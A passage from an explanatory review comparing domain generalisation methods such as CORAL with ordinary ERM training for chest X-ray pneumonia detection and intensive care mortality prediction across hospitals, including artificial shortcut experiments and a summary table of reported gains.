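CORAL scored 0.038 higher than ERM under both ways of choosing settings, but ERM's scores varied so much between repeats that the difference could be due to chance. When the networks learned eight findings together, CORAL scored slightly lower than ERM (0.855 against 0.862). With settings chosen on data from the training hospitals, the seven methods meant to survive a change of hospital averaged 0.02 below ERM on pneumonia.

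An ordinary network trained on PadChest's own images reached 0.841, so CORAL recovered about a third of the performance ERM had lost by training on images from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital could train on its own data, which beat domain generalisation in almost every case in their experiments. Such a network also learns local shortcuts and labelling habits, so its score is a poor guide to its performance at other hospitals.

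They also added artificial shortcuts. In one X-ray experiment, they discarded images until pneumonia was far more common in men than in women at the training hospitals but equally common in both sexes at the test hospital. ERM's AUC fell to 0.640, and the best special method, again CORAL, reached 0.653.

The special methods did somewhat better with intensive care records. Zhang and colleagues added a false feature that matched the patient's outcome about 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. ERM's AUC for predicting death was 0.305, and the special methods reached 0.317 to 0.400. Without the false feature, ERM's AUC was 0.879. Choosing ERM's settings on patients for whom the feature was uninformative raised its AUC to 0.678, a much larger gain than any special method had achieved with settings chosen on data from the training hospitals. For artificial shortcuts, the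 choice of validation data can therefore matter more than the choice of method.

The results may be weak partly because two hospitals are too few to show which features are stable. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) describes networks whose features became indistinguishable across the training sources but still differed for images from an unseen source. Differences in hospitals' labelling rules are another likely reason, because making the features of two hospitals' images more alike cannot reconcile different definitions of pneumonia.

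Results have been more favourable on other medical images. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and VREx clearly beat ERM at diagnosing eye disease. In the chest X-ray tests by Bai and colleagues, three existing methods also beat ERM, by 0.025 to 0.030.

### Artificial and natural gains side by side

The table gives the main results as accuracy for the artificial tests and AUC for the natural ones, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.

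| Study | Method | Difference between training and test | Data used to choose settings | ERM | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puli and colleagues | Weighting by the border | Artificial | Training mixture | 37% | 61% |
| Bellot and van der Schaar | Equal gradients | Artificial | Training mixtures | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Balanced batches | Natural | A third collection | 0.82 | 0.86 |
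| Janizek and colleagues | Hiding the view | Natural | Training hospital | 0.703 | 0.739 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CORAL, the best of seven | Natural | Training hospitals | 0.718 | 0.756 |
| Bai and colleagues | Hospital as instrument | Natural | Training hospitals | 0.801 | 0.842 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Hiding the hospital | Natural | Labelled test images | 0.830 | 0.866 |

All five natural gains round to 0.04, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Tetteh et al., Janizek et al. and Bai et al. each tested a method they had proposed, and CORAL was the best of seven methods. Only the results of Janizek et al., Zhang et al. and Hossain et al. are for pneumonia alone, and Hossain et al. used the test labels to pick each adapted network's best score.

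The balanced three-source benchmark tests matching methods on sources that differ naturally, but its training images also contain an inserted position clue, so it falls between the two kinds of test.
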